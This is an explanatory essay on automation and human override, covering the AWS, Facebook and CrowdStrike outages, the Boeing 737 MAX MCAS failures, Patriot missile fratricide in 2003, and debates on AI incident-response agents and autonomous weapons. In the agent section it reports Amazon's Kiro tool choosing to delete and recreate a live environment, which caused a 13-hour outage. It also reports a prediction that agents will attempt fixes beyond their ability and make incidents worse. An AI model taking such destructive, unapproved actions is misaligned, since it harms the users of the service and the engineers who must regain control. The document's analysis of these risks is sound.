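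AWS has since planned a limit on how much equipment the health checks can remove, a test of recovery from mass lease failure, and better controls on incoming work. Hochstein points out that the limit is more automation. The limit is still a better idea than another alarm because it restricts the damage whatever the cause, as the capital limit that Knight lacked would have done.

### Facebook and CrowdStrike: when engineers have to go in person

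Facebook's engineers had an even harder time on 4 October 2021, when a command meant to measure spare capacity during routine maintenance disconnected the network that links the company's data centres. A checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug, as Facebook (2021) explains. The company's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they automatically stopped advertising their location to the internet. This left nobody outside able to find Facebook's services.

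Engineers could not connect remotely either, because both the usual connection and the backup were down, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Jonathan Zittrain, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Facebook Is Down* (2021), said Facebook had "locked its keys in the car". Once inside, engineers had to restore services gradually, since a sudden surge in demand could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They had practised this in drills that took whole regions offline. Facebook considers the extra security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That seems reasonable, but it does not justify having a backup connection that fails together with the main one.

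In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. The repair was simple and people soon understood it, but someone had to restart each of these computers in a special mode and delete a file, which took some organisations days. AWS's engineers, by contrast, could repair a whole region remotely.

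### Why so many organisations failed together

Reuters called the AWS outage the biggest internet disruption since CrowdStrike's, according to CU Boulder's *AWS down* (2025). Both were so large because many organisations relied on one supplier, which can be a sensible choice for each organisation. Suppose 1,000 firms run their own computers, and each is offline for ten hours a year at random times. On average, about one firm is offline at any moment, and its customers can go elsewhere. If all 1,000 move to a supplier that is offline for only five hours a year, each firm's downtime halves, but they all go offline together and customers have nowhere else to go during those five hours.

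Low prices and large capacity attract customers to the Virginia region, as Gergely notes, and some AWS services elsewhere depend on it. For about an hour and a half that night, customers in every region could not use one common type of login for Amazon's data warehouse, because it relied on Virginia. At least 11 of the 18 major failures for which AWS published summaries between 2011 and October 2025 occurred in that region. Virginia is the largest region, so this count does not show that it is badly run.

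Customers could do little to intervene. Those who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them, but the copies fell behind. Others could not report a problem for almost three hours. AWS's support site had moved to another region as planned, but an account-checking system returned invalid answers that locked out legitimate users. Shared suppliers have remained a problem. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November that affected police departments, schools and OpenAI.

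### Whether AI agents should respond first

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, could read hundreds of alarms much faster than AWS's engineers did. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) wants agents to investigate every alert, fix what they can, and wake a person only for new kinds of problems, with the evidence already collected. He argues that teams now ignore small warning signs to spare their engineers' attention, and that AI-written code changes faster than people can work out what has broken. Although Tane sells software for this purpose, the problem he describes is real.

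Amazon's own use of agents gives his case some support. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026) describes an agent that posts a diagnosis within 14 minutes of an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The engineer on duty then only has to read it and decide what to do. The example comes from a team describing its own product, so it gives little evidence of how often such diagnoses are wrong. The agent also had read-only access to AWS accounts, which is much less authority than it would need to make repairs without approval.

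Hochstein's objection in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) concerns agents that can make repairs. He expects them to handle many incidents well, but he also expects that one day an agent will face a problem it cannot solve, try to fix it anyway, and make it worse. People will join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done. They may even have to deal with agents that keep making changes. AWS's engineers had to stop a much simpler program before they could safely repair its records.

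Tane's plan depends on an agent recognising when a problem is beyond it. The automated diagnosis in October 2025 was wrong about the main fault, though experienced people believed it too. Newer AI models are much better at reading logs, but Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, reports that they still struggle to tell causes from correlations. Howard's team had this problem when it studied the outage afterwards with Amazon's AI assistant, which picked out an anomaly that was an effect of the fault. The anomaly still helped the engineers narrow their search.

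In December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's Kiro AI tool make changes to a service that displays customers' costs. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon called the event extremely limited and blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause trouble with any developer tool. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems. Amazon is right that access was the problem, but an agent also needs access to make repairs.

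*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) argues that agents could also make engineers less skilled, because engineers learn how a system behaves by dealing with routine incidents. The experienced engineers who helped AWS in October had learned their system by building and running it.

In Salter's *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (2026), Beth Adele Long, who advises companies on incidents, favours read-only access because any permission powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. The software founder Nawaz Dhandala would go a little further. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), he says he would now let an agent investigate and write a fix overnight, then wake an engineer to approve it, though he would not have done so six months earlier. The programme's host did not think he could do it even now.

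The case for read-only agents is strong because they offer much of the gain in speed at little risk. Letting agents make repairs is harder to justify, except for small changes that people can easily reverse. A firm that allows repairs should at least limit how much an agent can change at once and give engineers a tested way to cut off its access. But those precautions take time and money, and a competitor without them may recover faster from most incidents. Tane predicts that teams which hand first response to agents will look reckless until the change comes to seem inevitable.

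## The Boeing 737 MAX: how commercial rivalry weakened the pilots' ability to override

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On each flight, a faulty sensor led software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The earlier cases offer only indirect evidence that competition weakened people's ability to intervene, but Boeing's own e-mails and contracts show how commercial aims affected what pilots knew about the automation.

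Many of these documents appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft. But it quotes the records at length and includes some of Boeing's replies.

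### New engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and would probably prefer a new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By July 2011 Boeing had changed its mind, and American had agreed to buy 100 of the re-engined 737s as well as 260 aircraft from Airbus.

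An industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft design would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing also believed that it lacked the time for a new design. Updating a proven aircraft was not reckless in itself, but the 737 dated from the 1960s and sat too close to the ground for the larger engines to fit in the old position. Engineers mounted them further forward and higher, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. This could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

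Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which the chief project engineer called a "design objective". In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing $200 million to $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have reduced that by about 7 to 8%.

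### What MCAS did

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle as certification rules required. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail whose angle tends to raise or lower the nose. Pilots adjust this angle, which is called trimming the aircraft, with electric switches or a hand-turned wheel. MCAS trimmed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

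The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The sensors sit on the outside of the aircraft, where birds and airport equipment sometimes damage them. If the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches, but it could start again five seconds later.

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Two activations could now move it 5 degrees, which would previously have taken nine. After the first crash, investigators found in a simulator that two activations made the control column too heavy to move if the pilot did nothing to counter them. Boeing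 had not repeated its failure analysis when it made MCAS stronger.

Boeing had already built a more forgiving version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off just by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, pilots had to recognise a runaway stabiliser, flip two cut-out switches to disconnect its electric motor, and then trim by hand.

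### Keeping MCAS out of the manuals

In May 2013 Boeing employees discussed whether to drop the name MCAS. According to an entry in a company database, "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" because manuals and training would have to change. The employees decided to keep the name inside Boeing but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They feared that presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

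On 30 March 2016, about three hours after two senior managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been strengthened, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew. He later wrote of simulator training that "Boeing will not allow that to happen", and boasted of saving the company money by talking airlines out of it. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

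Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company had left out details that pilots did not need. Too much detail can make a manual harder to use, but according to the 2013 records, Boeing played down MCAS because of cost and training. Boeing has a better answer to the charge that it hid MCAS from regulators, because its employees repeatedly mentioned the system to them by name and sometimes described it as new.

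The training goal affected other equipment too. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

An alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed also did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft because of a software error. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

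### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. These authorised representatives know the aircraft well, and using them saves the FAA a lot of work, but their employer has an interest in the result. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, then delegated both within about three months of certifying the aircraft in March 2017. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported "undue pressure".

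One representative agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. Another asked in December 2015, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The same engineer raised concerns again in June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS kept undoing the pilot's trim. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty. Participants in a review meeting then concluded that other systems would react to a false reading and that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS to deal with one. The chief project engineer, who had approved the stronger version, later said he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

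An international panel of aviation authorities, quoted by the committee, found that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, spread among different groups. The panel thought FAA staff would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had fully understood it. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no violation of the rules, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules might not have been enough.

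### Four seconds or more than ten

Boeing accepted the risk of relying on one sensor partly because it expected pilots to deal with a failure. FAA guidance assumed they would respond to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, one test pilot took about four seconds, helped by teamwork. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

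The engineer who reported the test asked colleagues whether they should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it in time. Under FAA guidance, no single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophic failure, so a catastrophic rating would have been hard to reconcile with using one sensor. Boeing chose the less serious rating, "hazardous", assuming that pilots had training and worked together. Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or their pilots about it.

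The test showed that four seconds was not a safe assumption even for professional test pilots, who presumably expected something to go wrong. But it involved two pilots in a high-speed turn, more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger, so it cannot show how long an airline pilot would typically take to respond. The international panel found no studies to support the FAA's four-second figure.

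A real sensor failure was also more confusing than the test. It could produce false speed and altitude warnings and make the control column shake, as it does when the aircraft is close to a stall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all these warnings at once. Bainbridge's irony applied especially strongly because the pilots had to take over from automation that most of them had never heard of.

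### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled to control the aircraft. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised the problem and told them to use the cut-out switches. The crew trimmed by hand for most of the flight and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser's movements or that the crew had used the switches.

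A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots kept countering it but did not use the cut-out switches. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Within days, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions on handling such a failure, without mentioning MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed soon after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew used the cut-out switches, which stopped it but also disabled their electric trim. The first officer then tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working.

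The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying very fast. At high speed, the force of the air on the tail can make the hand wheel extremely hard to turn. The pilots apparently restored electric power so that they could trim with the switches. They made two brief nose-up adjustments, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived. It crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

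| Condition | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air, 29 October | Ethiopian, 10 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing the fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding it | Yes, with a third pilot's help | Apparently not | Enough to use the switches |
| Time | Enough | Minutes, with many warnings | Minutes, with speed increasing |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A control that works | Switches and hand trim worked | Crew did not use the switches | Switches worked, but hand trim did not |
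| A stop they could afford | Yes | Not tried | Not without a way to trim |

The main difference between the two Lion Air flights was how well the pilots understood the problem. The Ethiopian crew understood more, but after they stopped MCAS, the control they needed did not work when they tried it. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on all three flights, and that none of their responses matched what Boeing had assumed.

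The FAA could also have intervened between the crashes. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. It did not ground the fleet until 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. Grounding the fleet was expensive. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day for each of its 34 MAX aircraft, or nearly $2.3 million a day in total.

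### Maintenance and the Lion Air crew

Indonesian investigators put only part of the blame for the Lion Air crash on Boeing. Their head, Soerjanto Tjahjono, named nine contributing factors and said that avoiding any one of them might have prevented the crash, according to Antara. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that the factors included design errors and missing information about handling a failure. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) also lists maintenance problems and pilot errors.

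The maintenance failures were serious. A mechanic supplied photographs as evidence of the sensor work, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later closed the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor. A complete entry in the maintenance log might have helped the second crew. Inexperience explains little, despite Lion Air's reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots, because this captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer had more than 4,200.

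### How much rivalry explains

Commercial pressure convincingly explains why pilots knew so little about MCAS. Competition from Airbus's new aircraft pushed Boeing into updating the 737. Boeing sold the update partly on cheap training, and its employees then played down MCAS to protect that advantage.

The evidence that rivalry made MCAS itself dangerous is weaker. Boeing made MCAS more powerful to meet a certification requirement. The engineers who dismissed concerns about false readings and repeated activation argued that pilots or other systems would cope, not that a better design would cost too much. Time pressure may have made them more willing to accept those arguments, but Boeing also made poor safety assumptions on the 787, an entirely new aircraft. After two battery fires grounded the 787 in 2013, the NTSB criticised those assumptions and the FAA's oversight, much as investigators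 later did with the MAX.

Boeing could still afford to pay for safety despite the competition. It spent $43.1 billion on buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, about six times the estimated saving from updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. By January 2020 it estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest discount it could have owed Southwest. If that discount had been the only cost of simulator training, cutting the chance of such a loss by just over two percentage points would have justified it. The real cost would have been higher, since other airlines also wanted cheap training. Still, Boeing looks more like Knight, which underestimated a risk to itself, than like a firm with no financial reason to be careful, although the passengers and crews suffered the worst of the harm.

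Poor engineering therefore seems the more important cause of the crashes, and closer regulation might have caught it. A version of MCAS like the tanker's would probably have prevented both crashes even if the pilots had never heard of it. Better training might well have saved the second Lion Air flight. It is less clear that it would have saved the Ethiopian flight, though simulator practice could have taught the crew to control their speed and trim before using the cut-out switches.

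### What changed, and what investigators still dispute

Boeing changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can now always overcome it by pulling back on the control column, which they do naturally when the nose drops. The new design is much closer to the tanker's. In January 2020 Boeing recommended the simulator training that it had spent years trying to avoid. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

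In December 2022, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reopened the argument about the crew's role. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the report gave the single probable cause as repeated MCAS activation caused by false sensor data. The NTSB wanted the crew's handling of the emergency included as a cause. Ethiopia left the NTSB's comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. A month later, the NTSB (2023) objected to several more of the findings.

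French investigators also published separate comments. Some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said investigators should have asked why the crew "failed to take meaningful action" (AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*).

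Both governments had an interest in the answer, because Ethiopia owns the airline and the United States certified the aircraft. Lauber's wording is unfair to a crew that did use the cut-out switches, but the question is reasonable. Leaving the engines at take-off power made the aircraft harder to trim by hand. The captain had over 5,500 hours on 737s but had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. Fuller study of their decisions could improve training without excusing the design. The NTSB itself pointed out in 2019 that aircraft systems should limit the consequences of human error.

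## Patriot missiles in 2003: a human veto with seconds to use it

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. People could have prevented both launches. But the crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and in the case of the F/A-18, the officer in charge apparently did not intend to fire.

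### What the crew could do

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. Its computer classifies an object partly by how it flies. The battery also sends a radio signal called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. If an object does not answer, the computer is more likely to classify it as hostile.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with air-defence systems for over 35 years, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

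The contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, far above any friendly aircraft. Patriot works at the lower altitudes where those aircraft fly, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But Patriot later had to stop ballistic missiles, which are often too fast for people to handle step by step. Failing to stop one can be disastrous. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that in 1991 a software timing error kept Patriot from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

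The more quickly a missile approaches, the less time the crew has to veto an interception. Suppose a radar detects a missile 90 km away that flies 1.5 km per second, so it will arrive in 60 seconds. If the computer takes 10 seconds to classify it and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, the crew has 30 seconds to decide. If the missile flies twice as fast, it arrives in 30 seconds and the crew has no time to decide. A longer-range radar or a computer that classifies faster would give the crew more time.

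### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed the jet's pilot and navigator.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, instead of only those Iraq was likely to have, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The battery queried the aircraft for an encrypted IFF code and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure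 that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery could not check for it because it had not loaded the necessary codes.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

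The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

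Accounts disagree about which mode the battery was in. Paul Scharre, a former official who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, says in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an operator had to approve the shot and did. Breaking Defense says Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The British summary does not name the mode, but it describes a crew deciding whether to fire, which fits Scharre's account slightly better. The crew could have prevented the launch in either mode.

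### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire. But this meant that a routine order to return a launcher to ready would now make it fire at whatever the computer had classified as a threat.

On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In Hawley's account, there was no incoming missile, and radar interference had produced a false track. The Patriot missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found an F/A-18 flown by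 Lieutenant Nathan White.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command said that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's aircraft for a missile, and that the command centre ordered the launch. The released summary did not explain the mistake. Hawley's account explains more about why Patriot fired, though it relies partly on his interpretation of the director's intent.

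According to Central Command, the matching reports made everyone more confident. That confidence was justified only if the batteries' errors were independent. If two batteries each mistake an aircraft for a missile once in 1,000 times, both will do so once in a million times if their errors are independent, but it can happen as often as once in 1,000 times if the same interference misleads both. *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The second report may therefore have added very little evidence.

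### Why an accurate system gave misleading alarms

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a small error rate can make an alarm unreliable.

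The table shows this with invented error rates. It assumes that the computer recognises all nine real missiles and has one chance to misclassify each flight.

| Friendly flights misclassified as missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

A computer that is right about 99.9% of friendly flights would be wrong in four out of five alarms. Patriot actually shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but they made up two of its 11 engagements. The same alarms would be much more reliable in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby. The board said Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited that kind of attack but were a poor match for Iraq, and recommended giving operators more control.

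The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the system. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Army bought software. The contractor built Patriot's upgrades to a specification set early on, and operators tested them near the end, when changing the basic design would have been too expensive.

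### Whether better crews would have helped

Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, but the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. The general who later asked Hawley's laboratory to study the accidents described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators could have made such accidents much less likely, because they would still have had very little time or information. This is too pessimistic about these two cases. The crew that fired on the Tornado mainly needed a rule telling them to wait when the threat was doubtful, and the crew that fired on the F/A-18 needed to know which mode their system was in. But a crew that always waits will sometimes wait when the missile is real, and judging when to wait does take skill.

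People did stop the shootdowns after the second one. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because getting permission would often take longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction turned out to do no harm.

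The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It also taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script.

Misidentification also happens with systems other than Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Nobody died, but the ship destroyed one aircraft and narrowly missed the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

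### Why rivals may give up their veto

Enemies can deliberately shorten the time for a veto, because a side that waits for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how America should respond if its rivals let machines make worse but faster decisions. Scharre discusses this problem in a podcast interview with Rodriguez.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose waiting does a country 10 units of harm if it is under attack, and firing immediately does 50 if the alarm is false. If the probability of a real attack is q, the average harm is 10q from waiting and 50(1−q) from firing. Waiting does less harm on average as long as q is below 50/60, or about 83%. A commander should therefore wait in peacetime, when almost every alarm is false, but may be right to let the machine fire during a missile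 barrage.

Now suppose the enemy buys faster weapons, so that the loss from waiting during a real attack rises to 100. The threshold falls to 50/150, or one-third, so it can now make sense to fire in response to an alarm that is probably false. The enemy then has to worry about a mistaken shot as well as a deliberate one, so it has a reason to make its own decisions faster. This resembles the two-firm game, except that dropping review is worthwhile only when a country is frightened enough.

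Countries that fear losing their nuclear weapons in a first strike have the most to lose by waiting. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect these countries to be the most willing to accept risky automation.

But the loss from a mistaken shot between nuclear powers could be far greater than 50. If it were 1,000, waiting would again be better unless the attack was at least 91% certain, even with the enemy's faster weapons. Horowitz and colleagues point out that nuclear-armed countries have spent enormous sums to prevent unintended escalation. They know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions. They also think automation can give leaders more time by processing warnings faster.

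Commanders have their own reasons to want control, since a weapon that attacks its own side or doesn't respond to orders is of little use to them. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US officer, called the speed of AI "very compelling", especially in space and cyberspace. Scharre (2018) also quotes him as saying that it would not be reasonable to let robots decide whether to kill people.

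The best-known case of a person overruling a military warning system happened in September 1983, when a Soviet computer reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the satellites to give a false alarm. CNAS treats this as evidence for keeping people involved, though nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

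People also make mistakes when they have several minutes. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after it appeared on radar. Several of them had wrongly reported that it was descending towards the ship. *Machine Failing* attributes much of the confusion to how the ship's computer displayed and labelled aircraft.

### Could there be a "flash war"?

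Some researchers fear that opposing automated weapons could start or escalate a war before anyone understood what was happening, much as trading programs caused the Flash Crash. Like trading firms, armies keep their software secret from each other, so nobody can test how rival systems will interact. The Forge, an Australian military journal, points out that a machine's mistake could also look like a deliberate attack. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) noted that war has no circuit breakers, since no outsider can pause it the way a stock exchange can pause every program in its market.

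Something like a very small flash war happened in Iraq within days of the Tornado's loss. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar. Each side treated the other as a threat, although they were allies. Unlike in a flash war, a person fired the missile, and the exchange ended there.

The analogy with trading is weaker for most physical weapons. Trading programs react to each other within a fraction of a second, but missiles take time to arrive, launchers run out of missiles, and forces have to be within range. These limits sometimes give people time to intervene. Cyberattacks and electronic jamming are much closer to trading, because one program can respond to another almost instantly.

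Pausing also has different effects in war than in markets. When trading firms switched off their programs in 2010, they removed buyers and made the crash worse. An army that stops firing gives the enemy less to respond to, so a pause by one side can calm the situation, but commanders may refuse to try it because it leaves their side exposed. Recovery is also much harder in war, because a missile strike can't be undone the way exchanges could cancel the worst trades.

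*AI and Autonomy in War*, a study by the American research organisation CNA, rates the risk from commonly feared kinds of autonomous weapon as low, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process of planning and approval. This is a good reason to doubt that one faulty drone could start a war by itself, but it is less reassuring if officials rely on machines throughout that process. In a fictional scenario by three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), national leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange after a flash war in which neither side used fully autonomous weapons.

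A flash war therefore seems possible but less likely than another flash crash. The more immediate danger is that many copies of the same weapon make the same mistake. CNAS notes that different people usually make different mistakes. In 2003, people halted Patriot after two shootdowns. If no one had been able to stop them, the batteries could have repeated the Tornado error wherever the same conditions arose.

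### Rules and disputes in 2026

The United States is trying to adopt these weapons faster. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

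The Pentagon last substantially revised its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, in 2023. That version requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt.

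Much depends on what "appropriate" means. Hawley says air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. He found that in practice it could mean little more than having someone sit at the controls. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

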